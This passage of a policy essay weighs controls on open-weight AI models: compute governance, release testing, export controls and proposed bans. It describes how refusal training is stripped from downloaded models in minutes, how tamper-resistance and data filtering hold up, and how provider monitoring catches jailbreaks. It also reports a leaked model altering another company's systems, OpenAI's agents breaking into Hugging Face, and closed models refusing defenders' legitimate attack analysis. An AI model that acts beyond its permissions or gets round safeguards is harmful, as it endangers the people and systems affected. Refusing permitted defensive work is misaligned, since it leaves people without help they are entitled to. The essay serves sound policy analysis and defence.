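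Locked hardware could meet some of these needs. A locked machine that ran approved models offline would keep a patient's words private, and its answers would not change without warning, provided that nobody could alter the model remotely. But it would frustrate people who build their own tools or modify models, and if it reported its activity, much of the privacy would be lost. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* describes a similar case in Windows disk encryption, where Microsoft receives the keys and the FBI can then demand them.

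The harder reply to answer is that many people would accept higher bills and duller horror stories if a lock would prevent even a small chance of mass death. The users' interests still matter, since a lock would certainly and immediately burden millions of people, while its benefit is much less certain.

### Whether restriction makes people less safe

The remaining argument, made by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is that restricting open-weight models can undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is especially concerned about countries that cannot train leading models. He cites a count in which only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics processors. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it on an ordinary server. If they lost that option, they would have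 to send their data abroad or go without AI.

His main inference is that restriction moves people from auditable services to places where nobody can audit their use, unless governments provide a supervised alternative. He cites a network, broken up by US authorities, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their employer had prohibited.

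Neither finding supports his argument much. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but nobody can tell whether the controls reduced risk overall without knowing how many other buyers gave up. The survey may even support the opposite conclusion. Employees who use a banned public chatbot escape their employer's supervision, but the provider can still filter their requests and close their accounts.

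The inference is especially weak for home use, because providers already can't see what someone does with a local model. If a ban persuades that person to use a hosted model, supervision increases. If they keep an illegal copy, they are about as hard to observe as before, although researchers may no longer see the modified models that people used to post on Hugging Face.

For restriction to make matters worse, the misuse that remains must become more harmful by enough to cancel out the misuse it prevents:

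harm after restriction ÷ harm before = (1 − share of misusers stopped) × (harm per remaining misuser ÷ harm per misuser before)

If a ban stops half of all misusers, and they are as dangerous as the rest, the remaining misusers must become more than twice as harmful, on average, for total harm to increase. If it stops only 10%, they need to become only just over 11% more harmful. Gomes's warning is therefore most plausible for bans that hardly work. He compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. That comparison supports the view that a ban would be ineffective, which is a weaker claim than saying it would cause harm.

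Gomes also argues that a ban on open weights would miss the real weakness, which is that customers can fine-tune some hosted models until they stop refusing. He cites an experiment in which this worked on an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a provider can inspect the training examples, withdraw the fine-tuning service or ban the customer, which it cannot do once a model has been downloaded.

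Access benefits safety more directly by letting outsiders examine the models. According to Lee, Howison and colleagues, researchers have used open models to audit training data and discover weaknesses in safeguards. Howard expects a larger community of defenders to find threats that a few employees would miss. Developers could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, as Casper proposes for testing before release. That would preserve some of this work, but the developers would decide who could check their models.

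Gomes accepts that limits on open-weight models may reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and he does not claim that these models are inherently safe or that restrictions always backfire. He prefers to let weights circulate while building controls into AI chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its capabilities. He acknowledges that governments could use these powers for surveillance or to punish rivals, so he wants any enforcement to require approval from several parties, the records to be independently audited, and the rules to expire unless governments renew them.

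Gomes's proposed hardware controls are hard to reconcile with his defence of open weights. One of his rules would tie models at roughly the current frontier to approved installations, so that nobody could copy them without permission. A developer could hardly offer such a model as an ordinary download. Gomes writes mainly about data-centre chips, but he also imagines the controls in all newly made AI accelerators, which could include gaming cards. If so, his alternative to restricting models would bring remote attestation, which Stallman considers a grave threat to users' freedom, into the home.

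## The case for controlling releases and data centres while leaving home machines alone

Governments could restrict which models become public, and who rents large amounts of computing power, without interfering with the computers people own. A developer would have to show that a powerful model was safe enough before publishing its weights. After that, anyone could run the model at home, alter it and keep it. Supporters hope this would stop the most dangerous models without the loss of control that Doctorow and Stallman fear from locked-down hardware.

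The drawback is that these controls would have to stop a dangerous model before it reached private disks, or at least delay it until society had prepared.

### Why data centres are easier to govern than desktops

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators should pay attention to computing power, or "compute". AI also depends on data and algorithms, but people can copy those, and trained models, almost for free. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them easier to govern. These properties apply less well to a home machine.

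| Property | Large data centre | Home machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Thousands of chips on one site, with a heavy electricity supply | One or a few chips in a private room |
| Excludable | Sellers and governments can refuse a buyer | Shops sell to anyone, and many people already own the hardware |
| Quantifiable | Regulators can count the chips and the operations in a training run | They could count operations, but the total would reveal little about harm |
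| Made by few companies | Yes | Yes |

A gaming card draws less power than an electric kettle. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes use.

Measuring computing is useful for training because more computing generally produces a more capable model. It is much less useful for judging what someone does with a finished model, because instructions for a weapon take as many operations as harmless text of the same length. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a 5,000-token answer from gpt-oss-120b needs about 5 × 10^13 operations. An H100 could do that arithmetic in a twentieth of a second, although reading the parameters from memory makes the real process much slower.

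A few companies design and make the chips in home computers as well as those in data centres, so a government could put pressure on them to restrict home machines too. This is why critics worry about locks. But Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation as one of their guardrails. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that some specialised models need little computing and could still be dangerous. Better algorithms and hardware will also make small-scale computing more capable.

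### Testing and staging a release

Testing a model before release lets evaluators examine it while its developer still controls every copy. They can check whether it helps people break into computers or make biological weapons, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. If it fails, the developer can fix it, offer it only as a hosted service with stronger safeguards, or shelve it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of this kind in a post on 27 July 2026. The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He argues that testing should establish whether a particular open model is more dangerous, so nobody has to decide this in advance.

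Exempting open-weight models from government review could leave out the models that developers can never withdraw. MacCarthy describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had set it up wrongly. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and could not withdraw them afterwards. The government's voluntary review appears to exclude open-weight models, and if it does, it would not cover this version.

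Tests can also miss abilities, because they show only what the evaluators managed to make a model do, and people may later improve the model with further training or better software tools. Evaluators also have to distinguish whether a model will answer a dangerous request from whether its answer would work. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which is good evidence that its refusals were gone, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked, which is harder to test.

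Staged release lets a developer widen access gradually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Security partners can use the early period to find and repair software flaws that the model can exploit. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, staff can watch how people try to misuse it. They learn less about what a careful attacker would do with a private copy, and a partner who receives the weights early could leak them.

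Competition also limits how long a delay is useful. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a developer held back its weights for a year, a rival might publish a similar model first. *Beyond the Binary* warns that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. Testing and staged release therefore need to be mandatory for all leading developers.

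### Hosts, hubs and rented chips

A government could forbid cloud companies from offering models that had failed a review or never had one. This would matter most for models too large for a home machine, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. It would probably also change which models many businesses use. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that by April 2026 Chinese labs accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts the share at roughly 61% in mid-2026. Both figures cover only OpenRouter, so they may not reflect business use as a whole.

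A determined customer could rent an ordinary server and load the forbidden weights onto it. The cloud company would have to inspect the customer's work to learn which model was running. Customers could also use a host in another country.

The rule would need to be narrow, because defenders use these models too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own hardware. Hugging Face said this let it do in hours what would usually take days. A limit on cloud hosts would still have allowed this, but a ban on using Chinese models would have forbidden it. Uren cites the case as a reason to oppose an outright ban.

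**Duties on download hubs.** Hubs could be required to check that each powerful model had passed its review and to remove any that had not. Modified versions would be harder to recognise than the original file. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If one Qwen model failed a review, the hub would have to work out which derivatives came from it and whether they had the same dangerous abilities. The duty would mainly hinder casual users, as existing removals do, because others could find a copy elsewhere.

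**Identity checks for rented GPUs.** Cloud companies would check customers much as banks check new ones. They would verify who was renting their chips and who owned the business, refuse people on a government list, and report unusually large jobs. The possible policies that Sastry and colleagues list include requiring cloud companies to report on computing used for training.

This can expose a secret attempt to train a leading model, which requires thousands of chips for weeks, but it is poorly suited to catching someone altering a published one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on 10 million tokens, about the length of 75 novels, would take 3 × 10^17 operations, or five minutes on a single H100 at full speed. Real training is slower, but the number of operations is still about 30 million times below the 10^25 threshold in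 the Sanders-Casar bill. Checking every rental, even small ones, would give investigators the renter's name after an attack. It would stop few attackers beforehand, because most would not be on any list and others could use a front company.

Front companies and foreign data centres are already a problem for the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers have been able to rent such chips in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this on 16 November 2026. A week later, the department placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and on six other companies in South-East Asia. Members of Congress also want to permanently ban remote access from China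 to the most advanced chips. These measures all concern large-scale computing and would not affect a person with a graphics card.

### Export controls and a ban on open weights

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends something abroad. The United States tried applying one to model weights in January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule excluded open-weight models, along with closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Gomes calls this the "open-weight paradox", because the rule left most open development uncontrolled.

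The exclusion made some sense, because a government can order a company not to send an unreleased file abroad but cannot stop people abroad from copying a published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so the rule offers little evidence of how well such controls work.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The most obvious candidates are unreleased weights and advanced chips. Hosted access is harder to control. When the Commerce Department demanded licences for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality and disabled the models for everyone.

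A licence requirement for open models would be even more awkward. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, because they also impose serious costs. Amodei defends controls on chips because China makes too few of its own to match American models. Chip controls might slow the arrival of dangerous Chinese models, but they would not affect those already available.

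Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the government bans. It could stop American companies from publishing weights, since it knows who they are and can fine them. It could stop most established businesses from using a banned model, because they face audits and lawsuits. Banning private possession would be far harder, because the police would have to search people's computers or require the computers to report on their owners. People who want to leave home machines alone can support a ban on publication but not a ban on possession.

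A ban on publication could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

### What the companies asked for in July 2026

A public dispute over a possible ban began in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. White House officials accused its developer, Moonshot, of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Commerce Department had already considered placing several Chinese labs on a restricted list, which would have effectively barred US companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out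 against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

On 24 July, a large group of technology companies, including Nvidia and AMD, published a letter defending open weights, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as isolated by its refusal to sign.

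Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that harmless open models are a public good. He wrote that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

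Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the former White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying against its Chinese competitors, and that Amodei denied it.

Amodei's post and the letter take the same position on bans but differ on timing, which matters more. It is sensible to wait for demonstrated harm with a hosted model, but with open weights that could be too late, so Amodei has the better argument on this point. The letter is more persuasive about ordinary open models, which help many people and which his proposal would exempt from testing. Much therefore depends on where the regulator sets the testing threshold, and Amodei's post gives no figure.

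The leading American labs want to cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models, but competition law can make this risky. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed that Congress give the labs a safe harbour from antitrust claims. In exchange, any lab that used it would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

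The aim is to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The Manhattan Institute also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Better models could make ordinary users safer, but they would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker could remove the safeguards from the American models too.

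The proposal would use testing to support more releases, which might make it easier for open-source developers to accept. However, a lab could decline the safe harbour, and a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to pass a model on time. The institute admits that the releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to companies copying the labs' best work. It believes that such models exist, but only in a narrow range.

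### The legal position in December 2026

No single rule covers all the tools above. The table compares the main laws and drafts that would affect the release or export of weights.

| Measure | Status | Models covered | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | In negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | The most advanced | Not announced |
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | Exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk |
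| China's draft export rules | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026 | Criteria include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Weights already published are reportedly exempt |

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US federal agencies to design a voluntary review framework, according to Compliance Week. A draft Senate bill would go further by letting the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

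The negotiators were two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. In January, Thune will stop being majority leader and Cruz will stop chairing the Commerce Committee, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to override only state laws that are less strict.

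**European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code, completed in July 2025, helps them comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards. The Act uses the same threshold as the Sanders-Casar bill, so it too probably leaves out gpt-oss-120b.

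China's draft rules would require approval to export some advanced AI technologies, including models that meet the criteria in the table. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and other hosted services. The commerce ministry promised to clear licences for open-source technology immediately on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice, and that the rules could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

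Models that meet the parameter criterion are far too large for home hardware. At four bits each, two trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, about five times the memory of AMD's next Ryzen AI Halo. The ranking criterion could cover smaller models, depending on which leaderboards the final rules use. Even so, most of the Chinese models that people run at home would probably remain unrestricted.

### One permissive country or one leak

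Controls on release have to work everywhere, because a single published copy can supply everyone. Suppose eight developers in different countries can each build a model with a particular dangerous ability. If each has a 5% chance a year of publishing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 34% in the first year and 56% over two years, assuming the events are independent.

If better rules and security reduced every developer's chance to 1%, the probability for one year would fall to 8%. But if only seven developers reached 1% and the eighth stayed at 50%, it would be 53%, and further improvements by the seven could barely reduce it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strict American law could achieve little if another country allowed the release.

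A second Just Security article argues that ending open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. MacCarthy's plan relies on China's cooperation, which it would encourage by making access to the American market conditional on passing the safety review. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would agree to limited measures because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too.

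China has promoted open models as a public good, and its companies gain foreign customers from them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. But according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators were reportedly discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) limits on exporting weights in July 2026, while President Xi Jinping reaffirmed support for open-source AI. Uren doubts that Beijing will tolerate releases of ever more powerful models with easily removed safeguards. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the October draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so now.

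The draft is encouraging for supporters of release controls because it would give China, the largest supplier of open models, a legal way to hold some of them back. However, an export licence is different from a safety test, and China could approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons or keep a harmless one at home to protect its industry.

Even without a global agreement, a delay could help if people used the time well. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is long enough for companies to repair many software flaws. The same delay would help much less against a new pathogen, for the reason Amodei gives.

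The size of the model also affects who could run it after a leak. If it needed a rack of data-centre chips, limits on cloud companies could still stop many people who had the file from running it, but those limits wouldn't work if the model fitted on a desktop.

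## Whether safeguards can survive on a machine the user controls

A safety review before release is much less useful if users remove the safeguards soon after downloading the model. Refusal training has proved easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, but researchers have tested it mostly on small models and in biology and medicine.

### Why refusal training is shallow

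A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Safety fine-tuning comes later, uses far less data and can teach the model to refuse requests without removing that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that says fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who holds the weights can change how the model responds again, and this takes little work because the model doesn't have to relearn the subject.

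*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as crime and election disinformation. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion. The paper also cites research in which removing the safeguards did not substantially reduce performance on general tests. The compliance rates do not measure whether the answers were correct.

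### Ten minutes without specialist hardware

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested modified models. The newspaper's report, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), describes how its staff used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details.

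The test is good evidence that people no longer need expertise to remove safeguards. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the report does not establish whether the code worked or the answers were accurate, and toxicology references already list the lethal doses of well-known poisons.

Modified copies also appear quickly. The removal program's creator told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models. GitHub, which hosts the program, said it does not ban source code that could help develop malware, because such code has educational value.

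Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told the US broadcaster NPR that removing a model's safeguards once required a senior data scientist and now requires internet access and a $400 laptop. His company sells protection against this kind of misuse, so he has a reason to stress the threat. But the low cost is not new. Sokhansanj cites a team that used technology available in 2024 to remove most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

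### What the counts of modified models mean

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story republished by Michigan Public, reports that Hugging Face has more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper got his late 2025 figure of about 7,000 by searching the site for two terms.

Other counts differ because the researchers searched differently. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, the pages where people publish models, but his keywords included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a safeguard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 candidates for *Consiglieres in the Shadow* by searching for related terms and for the names of mainstream models.

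A more informative count separates original models from copies.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Its search returned 17,727 candidate repositories. A language model sorted them and rejected about 30%, leaving 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on home hardware, and the rest were merged models and datasets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

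These counts measure supply, and a repository may have thousands of users or none. Download figures don't show how many people use a model either, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who downloads the same model to three machines may be counted three times, while a copy passed on by USB stick isn't counted. The removal program's developer claims 13 million downloads for models made with it, which could represent far fewer people.

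The counts are also weak evidence of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public programs on GitHub that used or recommended modified models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Someone planning a serious attack would probably not publish their program, so this sample can't show how common such plans are. It also doesn't measure the resulting harm.

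The figures are better evidence about how hard modified models are to remove. Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, often under other people's accounts. One account that had published 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate. However, three accounts produced 52% of all the repackaged copies. A hub that wanted to hinder casual users could achieve more by acting against a few prolific accounts than by pursuing each original.

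### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can try to make safeguards harder to undo. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on harmful and harmless examples, pushing its internal activity on the harmful ones away from the original pattern while keeping its activity on the harmless ones the same. If this works, the model can no longer use what it learned about the harmful subject. In a refinement of this method, the developer also disturbs the internal activity to try to bring the harmful answers back, and trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

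Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the computer processes a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters once. According to Casper, the best methods of this kind hold for a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. That is a small obstacle because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

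Fine-tuning can also remove the protection by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no attempt to restore knowledge of biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore weaken the safeguard.

Defences can also fail against attacks that their designers did not test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known methods that involved no fine-tuning raised the attackers' success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

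The defences are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, applying it to 21 models with nine kinds of attack. A developer's claim that its model resists tampering means little unless the developer also says which attacks it tried and for how long.

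In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that it is far too early to dismiss these methods. That is a good reason to fund more research, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model this year has to rely on defences that already exist.

OpenAI was more cautious with gpt-oss. Before release, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to test what would happen if the safeguards failed, and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Hundreds of modified versions appeared after the release. Özcan and colleagues object that comparing a model with those already available is a shifting standard, since each release adds to them, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight.

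### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns a subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and, for the others, removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers began with a list of relevant terms. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of them, 8% to 10% of the total. A milder version, used in the last part of training, passed those documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

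The researchers then tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

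The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good text rather than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering would work best against unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from a model's help. But they acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects an attack's success.

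Filtering also fails when somebody adds the missing information to the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it. Their point is reassuring when the missing information is a single fact, but less so if a capable model can explain and combine many difficult papers.

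These models were also small, handled only text and had not been trained as chat assistants. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of durable protection than the work on refusals and circuit breaking.

Some developers already filter their data. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI did so for gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they evaluated the result, so outsiders could not judge how much protection the filtering gave.

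### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming contained one sentence on infectious disease, their method could hide that sentence and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

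The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as with a model whose developer had tried to erase it after training. However, larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, relative to their original training.

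These experiments also address an objection from Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, who told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The objection may therefore apply to only some kinds of filtering.

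In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical research an attacker would need in order to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
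|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then erasing knowledge after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as resistant as document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 novels, and an H100 at full speed could do the arithmetic in about 13 seconds. The result is not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured its answers to questions. Suppression's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared during a longer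 attack.

### Why filtering suits pathogens better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

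Making a pathogen more dangerous depends partly on specialised facts and laboratory methods, which a developer can try to identify and remove. Hacking also involves some narrow knowledge, such as the details of a particular software flaw, but much of it depends on reading code, understanding networks and noticing mistakes. A model can learn these skills from ordinary programming material. Repairing a program takes the same skills, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also ruin the model as a programming assistant.

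Even medicine is not easy to separate from related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised a measure of error by 4.09 on medical questions, but also by 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects. Hacking is most closely related to programming, one of the main reasons people use these models. This suggests that filtering would do more to prevent pandemics than malware, but that is an inference, since the experiments described here did not test hacking.

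Filtering training data also has the same weakness as other controls on release, because an attacker needs only one equally capable model that was trained on virology papers.

### What a provider can do after a jailbreak

Critics of restriction can fairly object that safeguards on hosted models fail too. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and NPR mentions that people have succeeded by phrasing harmful requests as poems. Rathi and Radford write that easily found jailbreaks get past even the separate classifiers around hosted models.

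The main difference between hosted and local models is that a provider can correct its filters and close the user's account after discovering a jailbreak. A modified local copy keeps working, and its owner can retry a request as often as necessary without anyone noticing.

Provider monitoring helps little if a person needs only one answer, because the provider may discover the jailbreak too late. It helps more over a long project. If a provider has a 2% chance of catching each harmful conversation, and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one in 50, compared with zero if the model runs locally.

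The 2% figure is invented, and a careful attacker could lower the odds of detection by spreading the work across several accounts. Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. But even unreliable monitoring could help stop a person who needs months of advice to grow a virus, though it would do little against someone who wants a single phishing email. That benefit disappears if the person growing the virus can get equally good advice from a model at home.

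## How capable a model people can run at home

Whether a model run at home can give advice as good as a hosted model's depends partly on how large a model the machine can hold and how fast it runs. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of both. It also depends on how far models of that size trail the best hosted ones. Researchers measure this gap with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and their results vary with the tasks and models they choose.

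### Memory and speed

The number of parameters and the quantisation determine how much memory a model's weights need:

memory for the weights, in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

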